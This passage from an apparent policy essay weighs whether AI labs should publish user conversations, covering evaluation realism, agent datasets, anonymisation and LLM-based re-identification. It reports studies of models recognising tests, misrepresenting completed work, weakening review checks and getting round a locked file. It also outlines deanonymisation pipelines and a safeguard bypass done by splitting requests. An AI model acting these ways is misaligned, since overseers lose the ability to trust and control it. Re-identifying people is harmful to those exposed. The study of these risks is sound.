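The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, differences in the prompts would have put forecasts off by a factor of no more than about 2.5. But both sets of prompts came from ChatGPT users a few months apart, so a developer that tested its model on another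 company's conversations would face a bigger mismatch.

### Why real prompts are harder to recognise as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To see how easily models can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mix of transcripts and asked which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so the simulated conversations looked no more like tests than the real ones did.

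Many of the traditional tests were recognisable by their format, because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. Real users mostly write because they want something, and their messages have few of these cues. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests tended to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. GPT-5.2 considered whether someone was checking or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests.

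Making user messages more natural doesn't fully fix artificial tests. In Petri, an Anthropic tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user while another model responds. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make the auditor's messages more natural. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not, because their story structure and harmful subject matter still made them recognisable as artificial.

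In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code made its audits harder to tell from real sessions. A judge compared each audit with a real session and chose the one that looked more real. The judge chose the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

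The problem is getting worse with newer models. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests less useful. Outside evaluators therefore increasingly need realistic prompts, but they have the least access to them.

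### Whether old public chats can do the job

WildChat is one possible source of conversations for outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, checked it against OpenAI's private data. They had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) write new final replies to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with self-harm or violence, and eight were misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with each model's rates in production, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

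They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. That range is wide for a single failure, but the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from rare ones. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

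The average error was smaller than this range suggests. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

Misalignment was harder to forecast than disallowed content. Across the eight misalignment categories, forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't. This small difference is encouraging for outside evaluators, who usually can't see the reasoning. But without the reasoning, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

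WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though people wrote them more than a year before that model existed, which suggests that old prompts can reveal new failures. They are less reliable for comparing models with similar rates of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

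For ordinary chat, fresh conversations from a frontier lab would probably improve an outsider's forecasts only modestly. Volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024 already provide much of the benefit, which weakens the case for forcing a lab to publish its customers' conversations.

This result calls for some caution. WildChat's contributors were using OpenAI's models, so their prompts may predict failures in ChatGPT better than failures in a rival's product. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility and urge other labs to run the same check. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that public data works well, because it is one of the companies a disclosure law would bind.

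Still, a law could require much less than releasing conversations. In the study, OpenAI showed how far people can trust WildChat by publishing rates and errors, without releasing any private conversations. If other labs had to publish the same comparison, outsiders could learn whether WildChat works for those labs' models too.

### How rare a failure a sample can catch

Supporters of a release might argue that a frontier lab's billions of conversations would reveal failures too rare to appear in a small public set. If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

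1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

Suppose the true rate is 0.003%. A sample of 100,000 replies would contain three cases on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. At a rate of 0.001%, the chance falls to 63%. For a failure that happens once in ten million replies, it is about 1%.

Estimating how often a failure occurs also takes more replies than observing it once. A test expected to produce three cases could produce none or seven by chance. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, a tester needs roughly 100 cases, which would take more than three million replies if the failure occurs in 0.003% of them.

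Volume is not WildChat's main weakness, although more data would help. Its million conversations give a tester a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.0003% of conversations. The largest of the four samples in OpenAI's own study was smaller, at about 700,000 conversations. A tester with a billion conversations could in principle find far rarer failures, but would have to pay for a model to answer and grade them all.

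Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare catastrophes, and OpenAI says that its method can't replace tests designed to provoke them. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prompts that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate to account for the uneven sampling. A lab's labels of harmful use would help identify those prompts, and would also help in safety training.

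### Comparing models from different labs

Labs can't easily compare their models on real use, because each sees only its own users' conversations. A public set of conversations lets everyone test models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four labs answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned, without a fixed list of what to look for.

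Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with published Petri scores. They had to infer some of the model names on the Petri chart from release dates, but found eleven models that appeared in both. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order and had a rank correlation of 0.973.

This is surprising because the two tests contain very different material. Petri's scenarios are designed to draw out deception, attempts to escape oversight and other high-stakes behaviour. WildChat is mostly short, everyday requests, and 3% of the sampled conversations were just a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals,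 in which case the agreement is little evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

The second explanation seems safer to assume. Scores on both tests improved as labs released newer models, and any two measures that improve with time will tend to rank models alike. A developer should not conclude from good behaviour in everyday chats that its model would not deceive its overseers if given the chance.

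The judge is another weakness because an OpenAI model may prefer replies that follow OpenAI's rules, and Sheahan and Carroll concede that the Petri chart may be fairer to competitors. They repeated the grading with o3 and only five of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Other labs could fix this cheaply by grading the same replies with their own models. Since 10,000 prompts were enough for the comparison, volunteers could supply a new set every year.

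### The gap in data on agents

WildChat works much less well for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Six of the misalignment categories relate most closely to this kind of work:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

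Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, unless they calculated the two figures differently. A few very large errors may account for most of the 37-fold difference. Errors were still clearly larger in these six, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and WildChat's contributors were chatting with models that did little work of this kind. The real rates came from ChatGPT. Forecasts could be worse for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where agent work is much more common.

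OpenAI can test agents on its own records in ways that outsiders cannot repeat. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks before releasing Astra, which received roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers have much more public data than they had a year ago. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had left in public code repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released records of about 4,300 sessions from the researchers' own daily work, but left out the prompts and the agents'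 output, so testers can't replay the sessions.

The largest set came from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collected 363,624 tasks, including failed ones, from 40,565 public repositories, with the prompts, the agents' reasoning and every tool call. GitHub already displayed these logs publicly, so the researchers didn't ask the programmers to opt in. That avoids the bias of a volunteer sample, although some programmers may not have expected anyone to gather their requests into a dataset. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, which ran mostly on Claude and GPT models.

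AgentLogs weakens the claim that only a compulsory release could produce large-scale agent data. But private use is larger still. Richards and colleagues cite a Microsoft study of 13.5 million Copilot conversations that published only summary figures. These public sets also all cover programming, most of it on open-source projects, so they can't show how an agent would handle someone's email, medical appointments or bank account.

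One person can also skew the results from a small set of volunteered conversations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent seriously weakened or dodged a check on its work, for instance by merging code without the required review. Almost half of these cases came from one programmer, possibly because that person had set unusually explicit review rules. Transluce also couldn't tell which models misbehaved more, because people had given them different tasks. A fair comparison would need to replay the same tasks with each model.

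A log alone is not enough to replay an agent session with a new model. An agent's next step depends on the files it opens and the results its tools return, and the new model may open different files. *SWE-Together* (2026) describes an attempt to turn 11,260 real coding sessions into tasks that any agent could run and a computer could check. Only 109 sessions, just under 1%, were kept, partly because the researchers chose strict filters.

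OpenAI addresses this by having another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to outside services.

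Publishing agent logs alone would therefore achieve less than publishing chats. To test agents as well as OpenAI can, another developer would also want the code and documents the agent had been working on. If the agent was working on a company's private project, those are probably the files the company would least like a competitor to see.

Evaluators can build some realistic tests without conversations released by AI labs. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue them, writing both the user's messages and the tools' results. When a judge compared each type of session with other real sessions, it preferred the continuations 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and Petri scenarios invented from scratch 29%. In 900 runs, no model stated that it was in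 a test, and five raised the possibility.

The method revealed clear differences between models. When the user only asked questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, about twice as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a locked file and the project's instructions forbade unlocking it. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed every time, while Kimi K3 tried to get around the lock in 13 of 100 sessions.

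These figures don't predict how often models misbehave in real use, because the auditor steered each session towards a chance to misbehave. OpenAI checked WildChat against its private misbehaviour rates, but nobody appears to have done the same for a public set of agent sessions. Until a lab does, outsiders can use these sets to find failures and compare models, but they can't tell how often the failures happen to customers. OpenAI could run that check with AgentLogs and its own Codex records, and would need to publish only the size of the errors.

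## How conversations are anonymised, and how people are identified again

Training and testing both need users' own words, so the lab would have to publish those words without revealing who wrote them or whom they describe. A careful lab would take six steps.

1. Drop account data, such as the user's name, email address and payment details.
2. Find identifiers in the text itself and mask them.
3. Suppress rare terms that could single someone out, such as the name of an uncommon disease.
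4. Make the metadata coarser, for example by replacing a city with a country and an exact time with a month.
5. Break the links between one person's chats, so that readers can't combine them.
6. Attack the result with the tools an outsider would use, then repair or withhold the chats where the attack succeeds.

The first step is easy because account data is stored in separate fields. The other steps involve guessing whether a stranger could use a detail to identify someone, and they tend to remove details that make the conversations useful.

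### Masking identifiers

Zhao and colleagues removed personal information from WildChat using Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that finds names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and added their own rules for at least ten languages. Tools like this rely heavily on formats and have difficulty finding identifiers with unusual ones.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small language model that uses the surrounding words to decide what to mask. It masks eight kinds of text: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, a woman writes to a colleague about a product launch. The filter masks both names, her email address and phone number, a project file number and the launch date. It leaves the subject line and the mentions of a meeting earlier that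 day and a revised rollout timeline. A stranger would learn little from what remains, but someone at the same company might recognise the exchange.

Privacy Filter caught 98% of the identifiers in a benchmark of artificial documents. At the same rate, if a lab published one million chats and 100,000 of them contained one identifier each, 2,000 chats would still contain the identifier after filtering. If each of the 100,000 contained five identifiers, and the filter had a separate 2% chance of missing each one, about 9,600 chats would still contain at least one (1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%).

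The 10% is invented, and the 98% may be too high for real chats. On a benchmark from a specialised field, the filter's F1 score, which reflects both missed identifiers and false alarms, was 54% before OpenAI gave it extra training and 96% after. OpenAI (2026) warns in the tool's model card that the filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials, and expects it to do worse on text that isn't in English. These errors would expose some groups of users more than others. OpenAI also states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

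OpenAI already shows filtered ChatGPT conversations to outside contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that the company was hiring hundreds of them to read and rate real conversations. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first. The company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, and 404 Media saw real prompts that contained some. The report doesn't establish how often the filter fails, or whether the details were enough to identify anyone. OpenAI can choose and dismiss its contractors, but it would have no such control over people who downloaded a public file.

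OpenAI was also unwilling to rely on masking alone when The New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It said it was scrubbing personal details and passwords from the chats, but would still push for the newspaper to view them only in a secure environment. The company had its own reasons to limit what an opponent in court could see, so its caution is weak evidence about the quality of the scrubbing.

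Rare terms need separate treatment because some, such as the name of an unusual disease, don't belong to any of the eight categories. A lab could count how many users mention each term and mask those that fewer than, say, 50 people use. But it would lose many questions about rare diseases and obscure software, where a chatbot's answers may need the most work. This method would also miss rare combinations of common words.

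### Metadata and the links between chats

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 people, after replacing each person's name with a number. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes The New York Times on user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes in one subdivision and several people called Arnold. The newspaper traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. The searches also showed that she often looked up her friends' medical problems.

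Each of these searches would probably have been harmless without the number connecting it to the others. Chat datasets can contain similar links. Zhao and colleagues reduced each WildChat user's internet address to a country and state, but they also published a hash of the address, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same address. They warn that the hashes and browser details could let researchers connect one person's conversations. Hashing can also fail to hide the address itself, because there are only about four billion addresses of the older type and anyone who knows the scrambling method can try them all, unless the publisher mixes in a secret value.

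WildChat has about five conversations per IP address, while a regular ChatGPT user may have hundreds. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier people are to identify when they reveal more. It took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large forum and smaller ones, treated each user's two sets of posts as belonging to different people, and used language models to match them. When the models were set so that 90% of their matches were right, they correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

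A release meant for alignment could leave out the number that links one person's chats, but people might still be able to link them. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart, and could match about a third of 5,000 users across the periods with 99% of guesses correct. Single chats would be much harder to link, because each period could contain hundreds of comments, but chats would be easy to link if someone pasted the same CV into several of them.

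### What remains after the names are gone

WildChat is a good test of ordinary masking because outsiders can inspect the result. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial Microsoft detector on samples that included 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. The detector flagged some kind of personal identifier in over 70% of users' queries, even though Zhao and colleagues had already masked them once.

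That figure overstates the danger, because many of the names came from stories and may be fictional, and the detector sometimes flagged code as web addresses. But it also found a real passport number and many access tokens, which work like passwords for online services. Translation requests contained identifiers 48% of the time, probably because people paste in whole documents. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive subjects that the detector doesn't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. WildChat may have attracted more of these than ChatGPT does, since people could use it without an account.

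A person's circumstances can identify them even if the text contains no identifiers. Suppose a user in a country of 60 million mentions that she is a nurse (true of one person in 100), has twins (one in 50), lost her husband young (one in 100) and used to compete in a minor sport (one in 100). If these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all four is

60,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1.2.

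The proportions are invented, and an attacker would still need a source that records the four facts, such as a local news story. But none of them is a name, date or address, so Privacy Filter would not mask any of them. The lab could delete some, but they may be why she wrote. If she asked how to tell her children about their father's death while working night shifts, a good answer depends on her being a widow with young twins and a hospital job.

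Conversations also expose people who never used the chatbot. Mireshghallah and colleagues give examples such as a professor's reference letter, which includes the student's mark and where the two met, and an email reporting what a named man had agreed to pay. People ask chatbots about a sister's drinking, a patient's symptoms or a manager's temper. Removing the account data protects the user but not the sister, and the user's consent doesn't count as hers. She also has no practical way to ask for the chat to be removed, because she doesn't know it exists.

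### k-anonymity and differential privacy

Statisticians have two well-known definitions of privacy that avoid guessing which details are dangerous. Both work better for tables and totals than for conversations.

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Quasi-identifiers are facts that don't name anyone but can identify a person in combination. Lermen and colleagues cite an estimate that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. To make a medical table 10-anonymous, its owner might replace birth dates with decades and postcodes with states until every combination in the table covers at least ten patients. The table can still reveal a diagnosis, since ten patients who share a birth decade, state and gender may all have the same disease.

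In a conversation, almost any detail could be a quasi-identifier, and long messages are rarely identical. Making ten chats indistinguishable would mean cutting each of them down to a summary such as "a parent asks about a child's sleep". A lab could count such summaries, but another developer couldn't use them to learn how to answer the parent. k-anonymity is still useful for metadata. For example, a lab could publish a chat's country and month only when at least 100 users share that combination.

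Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. Let M be the procedure that produces the release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

The number ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose δ is zero and, without Ana's data, a certain output would have a 1% chance of appearing. If ε is 1, including her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so anyone who sees the output learns little about her. If ε is 10, the probabilities may differ by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

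This works well for counts but badly for publishing what people wrote. A lab can add a little random noise to the number of chats that mentioned self-harm and report about 5,000, and the noise hides whether any one person's chat was counted. But if Ana's chat contains a sentence that nobody else would write, the chance of that sentence appearing without her data is practically zero. The formula then limits the probability of publishing her sentence to about δ, so the procedure must almost never publish it.

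Differential privacy usually protects the person who supplied the data, and its protection can be weaker for other people mentioned in it. If ten employees complain to a chatbot about the same manager, the manager appears in ten people's data, and the guarantee for him weakens from ε to 10ε.

A lab has to rewrite text to publish it under differential privacy. One method replaces words with random alternatives suggested by a language model, and gives a separate privacy guarantee for each token. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this method on interview transcripts. At an ε of 10 per token, no attacker identified anybody, but none of the information the researchers wanted to keep could be recovered. At an ε of 140, about 59% of that information survived, but the guarantee's bound was e^140, a 61-digit number, which is too loose to be useful,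 so any protection came from the garbled wording.

### How language models find people

After the AOL case, the best-known early attack used film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the records to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Lermen and colleagues describe the attack as comparing an anonymous set of ratings with every public profile and accepting the closest match if it is similar enough. In their own version, rarely seen films count for more, because two profiles that both include an obscure documentary are more likely to belong to the same person than two that both include a blockbuster.

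That attack needed data already arranged in a table. Conversations were safer for a long time because a person had to read them, note the useful clues and look for a match, but language models can now do all three.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models infer personal details from text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled by hand what the comments revealed about each writer's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. The best of nine models agreed with the labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there. Models could still infer many attributes after an anonymisation tool had processed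 the text, because such tools leave local slang and similar hints in place.

The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details, so the 85% doesn't apply to a random chat. Knowing someone's city and income is also different from knowing their name. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people by name, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names and links from the summary, and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

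They also built a cheaper process for large numbers of people.

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. A model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checks that choice and states how confident it is, so the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

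The researchers used this process to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45.1% of the owners, with 99% of its guesses correct. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues tested their method on people who had linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page and so weren't trying to hide. They acknowledge that their figures may overstate how well it works against people who are. The comparison with the older method is more informative, because both were tested on the same people. It suggests that the tedium of reading free text no longer gives people most of the protection it once did.

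### The Anthropic interviews

The closest real case to the proposed release began on December 4, 2025, when Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The participants included 125 scientists.

One day later, a researcher at Northeastern University told Anthropic that some of them were identifiable. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work, then had an AI agent search the web for publications that matched their descriptions. It found the right publication for six. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist, while the others narrowed the search to a paper's co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Commercial models have safeguards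 against such requests, but Li got round them by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks, such as finding a paper on a given subject.

Some participants had criticised colleagues, admitted doubting their own skills or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow. An AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

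Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By January 8, 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing else. Since March 23, 2026, Anthropic has told interview participants that it may publish their de-identified responses, subject to choices they make during the session.

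Anthropic's defence is partly convincing, because these people had volunteered for a study and agreed to publication. If a law required a lab to release its users' chats, those users would have done neither, so the lab would have a duty to anonymise the chats.

Lermen and colleagues used a simpler method to try to identify people in the same transcripts. Their agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and they judged nine of the names correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Li, Wen and Li counted 53 transcripts that pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Nobody has confirmed these matches with the participants, so all the counts depend on the researchers' judgement.

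### What stronger anonymisation costs

Li and colleagues compared ways of anonymising text on their 53 identifiable transcripts. They rewrote each transcript with each method, then had three AI models with web search try to identify the speaker again. To measure how useful the rewritten transcripts still were, they took 4,758 pairings of a fact about the speaker's background with something the speaker said, and checked how many could still be recovered.

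| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't infer eight set attributes | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
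| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per token | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

AURA first uses a web-search model to list the details most likely to identify a particular speaker, instead of using the same list for everyone. It rewrites the transcript until a model can no longer infer those details, then compares the rewrite with the original to see which phrases had to change. Finally, it writes several replacements for those phrases and picks the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least information.

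These results are encouraging for a lab that can put in the effort. They also show that the usual method gives little protection to people who are identifiable in the first place, since Presidio left about half of them exposed to two of the attackers and three-quarters exposed to the third. But 53 transcripts is a small sample, AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and newer models may defeat it.

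Wen and Li tested other defences against newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Nobody knows for certain who gave Anthropic's interviews, so they had a model write 822 artificial ones based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites. Judges did no better than chance at telling the real interviews from the artificial ones. Wen and Li tested the defences on 143 of the artificial transcripts in which at least one of 12 attacker set-ups had identified the person. On average, the attackers identified the person 75.1% of the time from the original text and 62.0% of the time after Presidio had masked it. At least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3% of the masked transcripts.

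Removing the phrases that had helped earlier attackers, which made up 2.64% of the text, reduced the average to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest and discounted them as transcription errors.

False details could be especially harmful in data meant for alignment. If the software changes a patient's age from 6 to 36, a correct answer about the dose of a medicine becomes dangerous, and a model trained on the conversation learns the mistake. The lab would have to rewrite the reply as well and check that it was still good advice. Li and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this harm, because they designed it for social scientists who study interviews. In some ways, false details might matter less to developers than to those researchers, since a request to fix a spreadsheet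 rarely depends on who made it.

A frontier lab could easily afford to test a million anonymised chats by trying to re-identify the people in them. At Li's price of up to $0.50 per transcript, testing each chat once would cost at most $500,000. Testing a billion would cost up to $500 million, so the lab would probably screen them with a cheaper method first, and would then miss any identifiable chats that the screening didn't flag.

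### Why a release can't be recalled

AOL deleted its file within about three days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available twenty years later. Any open release of conversations would be just as permanent, and the tools for identifying people in it would keep improving.

When GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, could search the web, it identified 26.6% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 transcripts after masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0%. The newer model is also from a more capable class, so the gap isn't due only to the passage of time. Still, a lab that had checked its masking against the older model would have thought most of these people were safe, when a model released fifteen months later could identify most of them.

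New public information can also make people identifiable. For a seventh interview, Li found papers by an overlapping group of authors but not the project's own paper, which was probably still under review. The scientist may become identifiable when that paper appears. Under European law, whether data is anonymous depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, so the same file could pass the test one year and fail it later. A similar dispute has arisen over EU rules that require Google to share search data with competitors.

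Blocking web search would not fully prevent re-identification, even if anyone could enforce it. Without search, three of the openly available models in Wen and Li's study identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from what the models had learned in training. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the average success rate on the 143 transcripts fell to 21.6%, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave that instruction out.

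Models trained on the conversations may also repeat them. Training makes each token of a text more likely to follow the tokens before it. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, someone who types the beginning may get the rest word for word. Staab and colleagues cite research which found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage is repeated more often. Most chats would appear only once in a release, which lowers the risk, but a letter that someone pasted into thirty conversations would appear thirty times, and developers who combine datasets may include the same chat more than once. A recipient who deletes the file would still have a model trained on it, and the model's users could come across a passage without having seen the data.

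### How far the attacks apply to ordinary users

Supporters of a release can fairly object that these experiments focus on people who are easy to find. The Hacker News users had published their names, the people behind Wen and Li's artificial interviews had websites, and the scientists had published papers. The interviewer had also asked the scientists to describe a research project from its first idea to its final output, and an answer to that can come close to identifying the paper. Most chats reveal much less. About 59% of WildChat's conversations are a single question and answer. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as an estimate for the whole population, and Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

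An attacker working through millions of chats also has to deal with false matches. Lermen and colleagues express the share of correct guesses as

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

Here π is the share of authors who have a matching public profile. Of those authors, the attacker identifies a share T correctly and confuses a share F with someone else. G is the share of authors without a matching profile to whom the attacker still attaches a name. Suppose 1% of a million authors have a matching profile, and T is 50%, F is 5% and G is 1%. The attacker would identify 5,000 people correctly and make 10,400 mistakes, so about two-thirds of the names would be wrong.

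Attackers can reduce such mistakes by acting only on confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one author in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its guesses correct. That would be nine people per million authors. If the same rates held for ChatGPT's more than 900 million users, which is a big assumption, attackers could identify about 8,000 people. Mistakes also hurt the people wrongly named. When Wen and Li's attackers had the right person in their search results but chose a different answer, they named a specific person unconnected to the interview 81.6% of the time.

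The average user's risk from a well-anonymised release is therefore probably low, and lower than a figure like 85.3% suggests. But the harm would fall mostly on people with unusual jobs, illnesses or family histories, and the experiments reflect their risk more closely. The low average also assumes that the attacker is a stranger who starts with only the released file. An abusive former partner already knows details such as a pet's name, a diagnosis or the date of a move, and could search the conversations for them.

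## What misusers could do with published conversations

People could misuse published conversations without identifying anyone in them. They could copy requests that got past a model's safeguards, collect harmful instructions from its replies, or learn to exploit people by studying how they confide in chatbots. They could also plant conversations in a lab's traffic before a data release, so that other developers train on them. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from experiments, not real attacks.

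### Requests that got past safeguards

A log shows what someone asked and whether the model complied. If the lab includes its own labels of harmful use, a reader can filter for the harmful requests that succeeded. Those labels would also be among the most useful fields for safety training, so removing them would make the data less useful to defenders.

People do copy published jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Nicholas notes that when WildChat users tried publicly known ones, they succeeded 70% of the time. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers mined public chat datasets for jailbreaks, but they did it to improve safeguards. Neither example shows a misuser taking a jailbreak from a chat dataset.

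Some jailbreak conversations are already public. *sharetrawl*, a dataset updated weekly, held 244,484 chats in September 2026 that users had published through share links. An AI model labelled 1,173 of them, about one in 200, as involving jailbreaks. People tend to share unusual chats, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower. Even at a tenth of the *sharetrawl* rate, a release of 100 million conversations would contain about 48,000 involving jailbreaks. These could also be more recent than the ones already public, since *sharetrawl*'s maintainers estimate that public chat datasets lag live traffic by six to 12 months.

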